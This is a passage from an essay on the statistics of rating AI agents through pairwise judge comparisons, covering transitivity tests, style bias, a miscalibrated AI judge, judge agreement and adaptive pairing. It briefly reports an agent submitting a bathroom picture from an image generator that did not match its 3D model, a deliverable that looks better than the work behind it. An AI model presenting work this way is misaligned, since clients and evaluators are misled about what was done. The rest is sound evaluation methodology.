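Judges can turn many of those 232 ties into wins and losses by comparing the failed attempts. Suppose they pick a winner on all 240 projects and prefer A's deliverable on about 154 of them, or 64%. If the judges had no overall preference between the agents, A's expected number of wins would be 120, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so 154 is more than four standard deviations above the expected number. A's estimated lead is 100 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about 54 to 146.

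Pairwise comparisons can often detect a difference between agents with a much smaller test than pass rates require. About 100 independent, decisive comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 64%, while telling a pass rate of 2.5% from one of 1% takes roughly 1,200 tasks per agent. RLI's median of 25 comparisons per pair is too few to tell which agent in a single pair is better, since 16 wins out of 25 give a p-value of 0.23. Its ratings therefore depend on combining the results of all the pairs.

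The extra precision comes from the judges' assessments of the failed attempts, not from a better analysis of the passes. The 154 wins are strong evidence that judges saw a difference between the agents' deliverables, but they don't establish whether A is also more likely to complete a project.

If A's 100-point lead carried over exactly to project completion, A's odds of completing a project would be 1.78 times B's, so a 2.5% pass rate for A would imply 1.4% for B. But A would get the same lead if both agents were equally likely to pass and A's deliverables won because they had cleaner formatting. Judges in RLI decide which deliverable is closer to acceptable, which should reduce this risk because they have to consider what a client needs. Still, a judge who calls a floor plan "closer" is predicting what it would take to fix it, without having seen the agent fix it.

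To check whether such predictions are right, an evaluator needs a separate measure of success. They could give the same agents easier projects of the same kind, where some deliverables pass, and see whether the agents that win comparisons between failures also pass more often. They could also keep the early ratings and wait for later versions of the agents to start passing the original projects.

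## Testing whether one rating per agent fits the comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a rating even if no single scale can describe the judges' choices, so an evaluator needs to know which assumptions a conclusion depends on and whether the comparisons support them.

### Three assumptions, from weakest to strongest

Suppose A beats B in at least half of their comparisons, and B beats C in at least half of theirs. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C in at least half as well. Strong stochastic transitivity, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests, requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Additivity, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes, fixes A's exact win rate against C, because the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of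 B beating C.

| Assumption | A's win rate over C if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | A ranking exists in which no agent tends to lose to one below it |
| Strong transitivity | At least 64% | Fitted ratings recover that ranking if all pairs have equally many comparisons |
| Additivity | 76% | Rating gaps measure the size of a gain or the distance to a human |

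Weak transitivity guarantees that a ranking exists, but the fitted ratings may get it wrong. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of such cases. For example, suppose agent A submits a corrupt file on 45% of projects and does the best work on the rest, so it beats B and C 55% of the time each, while B beats C 95% of the time. A should rank first because it usually beats each of the others. But when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted ratings put agents in order of total wins. B has more wins than A, so it is rated 77 Elo points higher.

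Strong transitivity rules out this reversal. If it holds, an agent that tends to beat another also does at least as well against every other opponent, so it can't have fewer total wins.

Most statements about the size of a gain depend on additivity. An evaluator relies on additivity when adding up the gaps between successive agents, or when using an agent's results against other agents to place it relative to RLI's human professional. But reporting only that judges preferred the new agent's work to the old agent's in 64% of direct comparisons requires none of the three assumptions.

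### A cycle among three failing agents

Suppose agents A, B and C fail every task, and the tasks are of three equally common kinds. On the first kind, A's attempt is closest to acceptable, followed by B's and then C's. On the second kind the order is B, C, A, and on the third it is C, A, B. A beats B on the first and third kinds, which make up two-thirds of the tasks. B also beats C on two-thirds of the tasks, and C beats A on two-thirds.

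No ranking can describe this cycle. Each agent wins half of its comparisons overall, so the fitted ratings are equal and predict an even split for every pair.

Now suppose the evaluator changes the test so that the first kind makes up half of the tasks and the other two kinds a quarter each. A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A and C each win half of their comparisons. The fitted ratings put A 60 Elo points above B and 119 above C. A has moved from a three-way tie to a clear lead, although no agent has changed. The ratings also predict that A will beat C 67% of the time, instead of the actual 50%.

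Full cycles require a fairly unusual mix of tasks. Three agents can finish in six possible orders, and in a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of random mixes of six such orders produced a cycle. Additivity is much easier to break, because once two of the win rates are set, it allows only one value for the third.

### Why failed attempts are hard to put on one scale

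Attempts fail in different ways, so a judge deciding which is closest to acceptable has to weigh different kinds of faults against each other. For example, one floor plan may be missing a room, while another is in a file format the client can't open.

Even a judge who applies the same rule every time can produce a cycle. Suppose the judge picks the better-looking floor plan unless it omits at least two more rooms than the other. A's plan looks excellent but omits two rooms, B's looks decent but omits one, and C's looks crude but is complete. A beats B and B beats C on appearance, but C beats A because A's plan omits two more rooms.

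The psychologist Amos Tversky found this pattern in people choosing between gambles, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Some chose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar, but the one with the better chance when the chances were far apart.

AI judges make cyclic choices too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two models to compare chatbots' answers to the same instructions, three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in ability and 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21–23% of instructions regardless of how similar the chatbots were, close to the 25% expected from random choices. The order of the answers affected at least one of its preferences on over 96% of instructions. Letting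 the judges declare ties, as RLI does, made non-transitive choices more common.

Cycles on single tasks often disappear when results are averaged over many tasks. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. But one rating per chatbot still did not quite fit the win rates. One chatbot tied with a second, which beat a third 68% of the time. The first should therefore also have beaten the third 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

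These results come from chatbot answers, which are usually usable, so they don't show how often judges' choices between failed projects are cyclic. Cycles might be rarer among failures, since Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 study of games in which cycles were most common among middling strategies and rarer among the weakest and strongest. But this pattern may not hold for freelance projects, because agents can fail them in many different ways, while weak players of one game may all lose in similar ways.

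### How the pool of agents changes the ratings

If the Bradley-Terry model fits, adding agents to the pool doesn't systematically change the rating gaps between existing agents. Otherwise, the gap between two agents depends on which others are in the pool. The table shows this dependence for the three-way cycle, with the original mix of tasks and the same number of comparisons per pair.

| Agents in the pool | A's lead over B in Elo points |
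|---|---|
| A and B | 120 |
| A, B and C | 0 |
| A, B and two copies of C | −58 |
| A, B and ten copies of C | −179 |

C tends to beat A and lose to B, so each added copy of C raises B's rating and lowers A's, even though A still beats B two times in three. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that someone could inflate an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

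Weak opponents can have the same effect. In the example with the corrupt files, A leads B by 35 points if they are the only two agents. Adding the weak agent C puts A 77 points behind B, because B beats C much more reliably than A does.

Adding copies of one agent can distort the rating gap between two others, even without a cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. These rates satisfy strong transitivity but not additivity. With one of each agent, the best-fitting ratings predict that A will beat C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%.

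Near-copies are common on AI leaderboards because developers release many versions of the same model. Whether the resulting errors are large enough to matter depends on how badly one rating per agent fits real comparisons.

### How well one scale fits real comparisons

Some of the clearest failures of a single rating come from games. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Three programs formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that evaluated positions with a value network, another that chose moves with a policy network, and Zen. The researchers also fitted a model that gives each program two more numbers to represent cycles.

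| Pair | Actual win rate of the first program | Predicted with one rating | Predicted with a second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

A model with a single rating per agent predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. Adding a second dimension predicted the right winner in all three, but it also added parameters that could be fitted to the same results.

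A fairer test is to predict results that the model hasn't seen. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairs, fitted several models to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates. Their alternative to Elo ratings gives each player a strength and a second number for how consistently it beats weaker players, and it can add further pairs of numbers for more complex patterns. On a simulated game that was half additive and half cyclic, Elo's predictions were typically off by 19 percentage points, and those of the alternative with four numbers per player by 5. On games with random results, extra numbers made predictions worse because the models fitted noise.

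The researchers found a fully transitive pattern among strong chess players on the website Lichess when they used only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft II was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

The best evidence on AI models suggests that a single rating scale works well for most pairs but less well for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, they compared the direct result with the result implied by the two models' records against shared opponents. If ratings are additive, a plot of the direct log-odds against the implied log-odds should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, but 1.28 for versions of the same model and 1.23 for different sizes of one generation.

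Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B (a lead of 105 Elo points), while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3% (73 points). A plausible explanation is that related models give similar answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ, and the better model wins more consistently.

This matters for measuring progress because a new model and its predecessor are closely related. Even if a leaderboard's overall ranking is sound, it could understate how often the new version would beat the old one. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, no model moved by more than 8 Elo points and no two related models swapped places. A smaller set of newer votes gave results in the same direction, but with much more uncertainty.

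*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also reports a good fit. The Bradley-Terry model predicted held-out comparisons by AI judges at least as well as each pair's own past win rate did. However, the researchers had first filtered the comparisons, which reduced the signs of a poor fit, so this result is weaker evidence about unfiltered judgements.

A good average fit can also hide disagreement between users. Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a single ranking can misrepresent people who want different things from a model. Using Chatbot Arena data, they show that a sizable group of users can prefer a lower-ranked model to all of the top-ranked ones.

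### Counting cycles

The simplest check is to count cyclic triads, which are sets of three agents where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that if every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cyclic triad, so longer cycles don't need a separate check.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940 to measure how consistent a judge is. If there are n agents, and agent i beats s_i of the others in a majority of comparisons, then

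cyclic triads = C(n, 3) − sum over agents of C(s_i, 2)

The first term counts all sets of three agents. The second term counts those without a cycle, since in each of them exactly one agent beats both others.

For example, six agents form 20 sets of three. If the top three form a cycle, the bottom three form another, and every top agent beats every bottom one, the values of s are 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The sum is then 18, which leaves two cyclic triads.

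The same researchers' coefficient of consistency, used in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), is one minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triads to the largest number possible. For six agents the maximum is eight, so two cyclic triads give a coefficient of 0.75. Random results would produce five on average, for a coefficient of about 0.38, so a value well above zero doesn't by itself show that judges were consistent.

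A judge whose comparisons contain few cycles may still give a different ranking the next time. Pokharel and colleagues asked three language models to prioritize homeless households and emergency patients. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, so evaluators should also repeat some comparisons.

RLI's design lets an evaluator count cycles among agents overall, but rarely within a single project. Each pair of agents is compared on 25 projects chosen at random from 240, so for any three agents, all three pairs would be compared on fewer than one project on average. To find out whether judges make cyclic choices on the same project, an evaluator would need to choose some projects and compare all three pairs on each.

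Finding no cycles doesn't prove that there are none. The usual tests start by assuming transitivity, so a small sample can easily fail to reject it (Toyoda, 2026, *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*). Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails and checks whether the results rule this out. It compares the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting win rates with their probability under the best-fitting win rates that violate weak transitivity. With many comparisons, a test statistic above about 4.23 supports transitivity at the 5% level.

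Even comparisons that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly may not reach the test's threshold. In the earlier example of a perfect fit, with 16, 16 and 19 wins out of 25, the statistic is 3.97. To reach the threshold at the same win rates, the evaluator would need about 27 comparisons per pair. With more than three agents, the statistic is the lowest value for any three of them, so a few closely matched agents can prevent a clear result for the whole ranking.

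### Comparing the ratings' predictions with results

An evaluator can also test additivity by leaving out all comparisons between two agents, refitting the ratings and predicting the missing win rate. Repeating this for every pair shows whether the errors are concentrated in certain pairs, such as old and new versions of the same model.

The check has little power with RLI's median of 25 comparisons per pair. With six equally good agents and no ties, the gap estimated from a pair's own comparisons has a standard error of 69 Elo points, and the gap predicted from the other pairs has one of 49, so the two could differ by almost 170 points by chance. Detecting a discrepancy as small as the 33 points between the two Llama models, with 80% power, would take more than 1,300 comparisons per pair. An evaluator with fewer can test all related pairs together rather than separately, as Bakshi and colleagues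 did.

Residuals by task type can find problems that overall win rates hide. For each pair and type of task, the evaluator calculates

residual = (wins − expected wins) / √(sum of P(1 − P))

where P is the predicted chance of winning each comparison. This formula treats comparisons as independent and leaves out ties. In the three-way cycle, the ratings predict that A will win four of eight comparisons with B on the first kind of task, but it wins all eight, for a residual of 2.8.

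One large residual among many is not alarming. Six agents and three task types give 45 residuals, of which about two would be above 2 or below −2 by chance. RLI has many kinds of work and few comparisons of each, so an evaluator should group the kinds of work into a few broad categories before looking at the results.

A further check is to fit a second dimension. In the model of Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent has a rating r and two more numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that A beats B are

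r_A − r_B + u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B

The last two terms can represent a cycle, such as the one in which each agent beats the next one in two of every three comparisons. If these terms improve predictions for comparisons the evaluator held back, one rating per agent is probably not enough. An improvement on the data used for fitting is weak evidence, because with six agents the extra terms add 12 parameters to fit only 15 win rates. On Chatbot Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that such flexible models reduced the overall prediction error by at most 0.02% and did worse than plain ratings on pairs that were not in the data used for fitting.

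Finally, the evaluator can remove one agent at a time, refit the ratings and see whether the gap of interest changes by more than chance would explain. Removing C from the cycle raises A's lead over B from 0 to 120 points. Whole families of models are also worth removing at once, because removing just one of ten copies of C would have little effect.

Ratings can pass all these checks and still reflect only a consistent preference for neater deliverables.

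### What to do when a check fails

To test only whether a new agent does better than an old one, an evaluator can compare them directly on the same tasks. Other agents then don't affect the result, but this takes many comparisons. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes reduced the typical error in a win rate to three percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there were. With only 25 direct comparisons, the typical error is about ten points, so slightly biased ratings could still be more accurate.

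If the residuals differ by task type, the evaluator should report a separate rating for each type. An overall rating then needs fixed weights that match the work it is supposed to represent. Otherwise, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. If judges disagree about how to weigh different faults, asking them about completeness and quality separately can show which one an agent has improved on.

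If the ratings depend on which agents are in the pool, the evaluator can use a fixed set of opponents as anchors and include only one version of each model. The results will still depend on the opponents chosen.

Reporting agents in a cycle as a group with no clear order is more accurate than ranking them by small rating differences. Voting methods can also produce a ranking. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Copeland's method, a simple one, ranks agents by how many others they beat by majority vote. Maximal lotteries, another method, finds a mix of agents that no other agent or mix tends to beat, and adding copies of an agent doesn't distort the result.

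The researchers tested voting methods on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, by using them to predict the players' finishing order in held-out games. Copeland's method predicted better than Elo, but the Borda count, another common voting method, did worse. On 54 Atari games, all nine voting methods ranked the same agent first out of eight.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates agents by their results against a mix of opponents that no agent beats on average. Copies don't affect it either, and it gives the three agents in a cycle equal ratings. When it also weights the tasks, it can ignore most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues found that it gave weight to only four of the 54 Atari games.

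Voting methods need weaker assumptions because they use only the agents' order on each task or the winner of each pair. They can support a claim that a new agent ranks above an old one, but not a claim about how large the gain is or how far the agent is from human level.

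## How scores can rise without a gain in capability

Suppose five successive agents have the same chance of completing a project, but each submits neater failed work than the one before. If judges prefer the neater of two failures 64% of the time, each agent is rated 100 Elo points above the previous one. The fifth agent then leads the first by 400 points, which means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison, even though clients would accept its work no more often.

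Errors in calibrating judges, choosing pairs, picking a scale or selecting tasks can also produce a false trend, and each leaves signs that evaluators can look for.

### Judges who prefer polish

Most of the evidence on what judges reward comes from chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asks why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. The researchers added a style term to the Bradley-Terry model:

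log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + γ × (x_A − x_B)

Here x measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and γ is how much that feature helps an answer win. The ratings r then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. This adjustment changed the ranking. According to Arena (the website's current name), length had the largest effect, and formatting such as lists and headers mattered much less.

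A style adjustment can't show whether longer answers win because padding impresses voters or because they cover more of the question. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, makes this point about the LMSYS result. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the adjustment to emoji and positive tone, has the same limitation, because models that sound more positive may also give better answers.

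The problem would be worse on RLI, where Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the launch deliverables were incomplete. If an agent learns to deliver the full eight minutes of video instead of eight seconds, it has improved, and adjusting for length would hide part of that improvement.

*RSI Arena* (2026) shows how little adjusting for style can achieve. Ten AI agents each trained a language model, and people then voted on the trained models' answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its median answer length was 0.78 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it. The adjustment also didn't bring the ratings closer to an independent measure, as their correlation with progress on benchmarks went from 0.73 to 0.72. Some of the link with length may reflect real differences in quality, since one model gave answers of under 150 characters 21% of the time, and many of those may have been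 bad answers. Lists and bold text helped more than length did, unlike on Chatbot Arena, so an evaluator can't apply a correction from one set of comparisons to another.

AI judges have similar preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not track concrete measures of either. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating each aspect of an answer separately made AI judges better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

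RLI's judges are better protected than chatbot voters because they see the professional's deliverable and are trained to spot common faults in AI work, such as images made of pixels when the client asked for vector graphics. But some faults are easy to miss. A judge had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to discover that GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom came from an image generator. A judge who looked only at the pictures might rate GPT-5.5's deliverable closer to acceptable than one with a duller picture and a sound 3D model.

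Judges' comparisons can also give a misleading picture of progress even when they correctly identify which failure is closer to acceptable. About 17.6% of the launch deliverables had corrupted files. Suppose an old agent submits corrupted files on 17.6% of projects, and a new agent never does but is otherwise identical. The new agent wins on those projects and half of the rest, for a win rate of 59% and a lead of 62 Elo points. If 2.5% of intact deliverables pass, the pass rate rises only from 2.1% to 2.5%. That increase is one extra project out of 240 and corresponds to 34 Elo points.

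RLI judges compare deliverables on both overall quality and closeness to acceptance, so a new agent that leads by much more on quality may be benefiting from a preference for polish. But judges who like a deliverable may favor it on both questions, so a direct experiment is better. The evaluator polishes copies of failed deliverables without fixing their known faults, then asks judges whether the original or the polished copy is closer to acceptable. If they choose the polished copy 64% of the time, polish alone adds 100 points to a rating. About 100 comparisons would be enough to detect a preference that strong. An evaluator who finds one can retrain the judges, require them to open the working files, or refuse to count rating gains of that size as progress.

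### An AI judge calibrated on failures

The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge work on RLI. The judge opened the tested agent's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. A single threshold, tuned to match human evaluators' pass rate on four earlier agents, was far too lenient for two newer ones.

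| Agent | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

This calibration was weak because nearly all the earlier deliverables failed. If each of the four agents attempted all 240 projects, the human judges passed about 32 of 960 deliverables. An AI judge could pass the same number without passing any of the ones the human judges passed.

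When few deliverables pass, a small scoring error can also multiply the pass rate. Suppose the AI judge's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for every agent. The earlier agents' 3.3% pass rate puts the threshold 1.84 standard deviations above their average score. For 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables to pass, its average score must be 0.92 standard deviations higher than theirs, but the human verdicts imply a rise of only 0.30. The AI judge therefore overrated GPT-5.5's deliverables by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, which nearly tripled its pass rate.

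According to the Center for AI Safety, judging these deliverables takes the computer skills that today's agents lack. An AI judge that can't operate 3D software well won't detect that a picture doesn't match the 3D model.

The AI judge ranked the agents in much the same order as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress. This is only partly convincing, because 0.90 is weak evidence with so few agents. With five agents, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90.

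More importantly, the two new agents were better, so a judge that overrated all new agents would also have ranked them correctly. The AI judge accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures. If it erred at the same rate on a new agent that had not improved and that human judges would pass 3.3% of the time, it would report a pass rate of at least 12%, nearly four times the earlier agents' rate.

Evaluators can look for a growing gap between the AI judge's verdicts and human verdicts on the newest agent. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues used human votes on 10% of the comparisons to correct an AI judge's verdicts on the rest. The uncorrected verdicts sometimes put models in the wrong order, and the correction helped recover the right order. But those votes came from a random sample of the same comparisons. RLI's calibration sample came from older agents, so an evaluator would need a new sample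 for each new agent.

Using the AI judge as a filter would take less human time. It passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables. At 11.4 minutes per judgement, three human judges would need about 25 hours in total to recheck those 43, compared with 137 hours for all 240. They would also have to check some of the 197 deliverables it rejected. If they checked 60 and found none acceptable, the other 137 could still include up to eight acceptable ones, which is a lot compared with the agent's 15 real passes.

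Human judges may also become too lenient with newer agents. Mazeika and colleagues asked judges to spend at most 20 minutes on a pass/fail judgement and to stop early if they found a critical flaw. This worked well when flaws were glaring, but as the obvious flaws disappear, judges need more time to find the rest, and a fixed limit could let more bad work through. To detect this, an evaluator can mix in deliverables with subtle faults that experts have already identified and track how often judges miss them.

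### When high agreement means little

The 94.4% agreement of RLI's judges on passes is barely above the 94.2% that two judges would reach by each passing a random 3%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For RLI, it depends heavily on the share of deliverables that individual judges passed, which Mazeika and colleagues don't report. The table shows its value at 94.4% agreement for different shares, assuming that both judges pass the same number of deliverables.

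| Share each judge passes | Chance agreement | Kappa | Chance that a second judge confirms a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

Judges disagreed on 5.6% of deliverables, and every disagreement includes one pass, so individual judges must have passed at least 2.8% on average. Only 1.7% of the launch agents' deliverables counted as passes after the majority vote and the audit. If both figures cover similar deliverables, those two steps overturned many individual passes. The final pass rates can therefore be sound even though a single judge's pass was unreliable.

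Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions until judges agreed at least 85% of the time. That threshold is easy to meet when almost every deliverable fails, because two judges who each passed a random 8% of deliverables would agree that often by chance. A better test would include many deliverables that experts consider acceptable, so that judges could not agree by failing almost everything. Evaluators should also report how often a second judge confirms a pass.

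When comparing two agents, judges agreed 56.9% of the time and gave opposite answers 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one judge picked a winner and the other saw a tie. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that judges nearly always agree on the direction of the difference, but this conclusion depends on the share of ties.

| Share of comparisons each judge calls equal | Chance agreement | Kappa | Same winner when both pick one |
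|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5% | 0.35 | 89% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.31 | 81% |
| 70% | 53.5% | 0.07 | 48% |

If judges called 30% or 50% of pairs equal, they usually agreed on the better deliverable when both picked one, but if they called 70% equal, they agreed no more often than chance. Publishing the share of ties would show which was the case.

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. If they all prefer polished deliverables, they will agree with each other and give higher ratings to agents whose failed work is neater.

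### Comparing only agents with similar ratings

Adaptive pairing is meant to save judges' time by matching attempts whose current ratings are close, so that judges skip comparisons with an obvious winner. In education, examiners use pairwise comparisons to grade essays and portfolios. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, by Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, reports that the usual method needs about 37 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.90, while adaptive pairing appeared to exceed that reliability after about 13.

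These figures refer to scale separation reliability, an estimate of how much of the variation in ratings is real:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the ratings)

Reliability rises with the variance of the ratings, even if that variance comes from luck. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce reliability values above 0.8 from purely random data. An evaluator would conclude from such a value that judges had found clear differences when there were none.

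Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, are compared ten times and A happens to win seven. A now leads by 147 Elo points. Another ten comparisons between them would split evenly on average, reducing A's lead to 70 points. An adaptive scheme instead matches A with other lucky agents and B with unlucky ones. If all the agents are equally good, these comparisons also split about evenly, so A stays level with the lucky group and B with the unlucky one. Few new comparisons link the two groups, so the gap between them remains while its standard error appears to shrink.

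*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when every essay in a subset was compared with every other, and 0.70 in a separate study without adaptive pairing. The final analysis raised the two lower figures to 0.84 and 0.72. Ratings from the non-adaptive study also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

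In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalyzed the data on 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. The table gives the standard deviation of the essays' ratings, in log-odds units, under several fitting methods.

| Method of fitting | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Common adjustment in education software | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
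| Imaginary results for every pair, weaker | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary results for every pair, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Adaptive pairing had tripled the spread of scores, from about 260 Elo points (1.52 logits) to 810 (4.65 logits). This alone can explain the high reliability. A reliability of 0.97 at the larger spread implies a typical standard error of about 0.8 logits. With the same error and the smaller spread, the reliability would be 0.72.

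The adjustment that worked best gives every pair of essays a small, equal number of imaginary wins and losses, even pairs that the adaptive scheme had stopped comparing. This pulls extreme ratings closer together. But the right number of imaginary results depends on how adaptive the scheme is, and the version that adds more of them shrinks the spread too much when pairs are random. Hamilton and Tawn also propose simulating the whole procedure, including its choice of pairs, to estimate the bias and subtract it.

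A good way to detect the problem is to have two separate groups of judges rate the same work. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays with a reported reliability of 0.95, so two groups should have produced nearly the same order. The correlation between their rankings was only 0.64. Different tastes could explain some of the gap, but in two studies of mathematics work the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9.

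The software's developers later required a larger gap between the ratings of paired items and at least 15 rounds of judging, which satisfied Bramley. Verhavert and colleagues prefer to compare new work with a reference set whose ratings are already fixed, so a lucky win can't change the opponent's rating. They found no inflated spread in their tests. For AI agents, old deliverables with well-measured ratings could serve as the reference set.

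When no single scale fits all the comparisons, adaptive pairing also makes ratings depend on which pairs evaluators choose. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that pairs compared more often have more influence on the fit, so different ways of choosing pairs can lead to different rankings even with unlimited data. Evaluators can fix this by correcting for each pair's chance of selection.

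RLI avoids these problems by choosing pairs and projects at random. Each launch agent also had around 150 comparisons, well above the 41 per item that *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends for estimating the spread of ratings. Kinnear, Jones and Davies analyzed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) and consider ten comparisons per item generally enough for a reliable scale. Both guidelines come from studies that compare many items, so an evaluator with a few closely matched agents still needs to calculate the standard error of each gap between their ratings.

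### Equal gains that look unequal

A trend can also seem to change because of the scale an evaluator plots it on. Suppose each new agent is exactly one log-odds unit more able than the last.

| Agent | Pass rate | Gain in percentage points | Ratio to previous pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 2.3 |
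| 6 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.9 |

The same progress is steady when measured in log-odds or Elo points, accelerates in percentage points, and slows down in the ratio between successive pass rates. All three descriptions are correct, so a chart of pass rates that curves upward as they rise from near zero is not evidence that ability is growing faster.

The choice of scale also matters when evaluators compare gains on different tasks. If an upgrade raises the pass rate from 0.7% to 1.8% on hard tasks and from 27% to 50% on easy ones, it seems to have helped mostly with easy tasks. On the log-odds scale, however, the two gains are about equal. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on another, so in this example the upgrade interacts with difficulty when gains are measured in percentage points but not when they are measured in log-odds.

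Geoffrey Loftus explained in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978) that a change of scale can remove many interactions. If we know only that a test score rises with the underlying ability, any scale that keeps the scores in the same order is equally legitimate, and the interaction may disappear on some such scales. An interaction survives every such change if the effect reverses direction. For example, if the new agent scores higher on easy tasks but lower on hard ones, it will do so on every scale that preserves the order.

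More than 30 years later, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, gave examples of how this problem can lead to wrong conclusions about forgetting and aging. They also surveyed textbooks, journal articles and psychologists, and found that most researchers were still unaware of the problem.

Scores of exactly zero are especially misleading, because two agents that both score zero can have very different chances of success. If the old and new agents both pass none of the hard tasks, the upgrade seems to have had no effect on hard tasks. Changing the scale can't reveal a difference, since equal scores stay equal on any scale.

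An evaluator should choose the scale that suits the question before seeing the results, then check whether the conclusion holds on other scales. A client who wants to know how much work to hand over needs percentage points. Log-odds are better for comparing gains in ability, but only if something like the Rasch model is true.

### Tasks chosen because an old agent failed them

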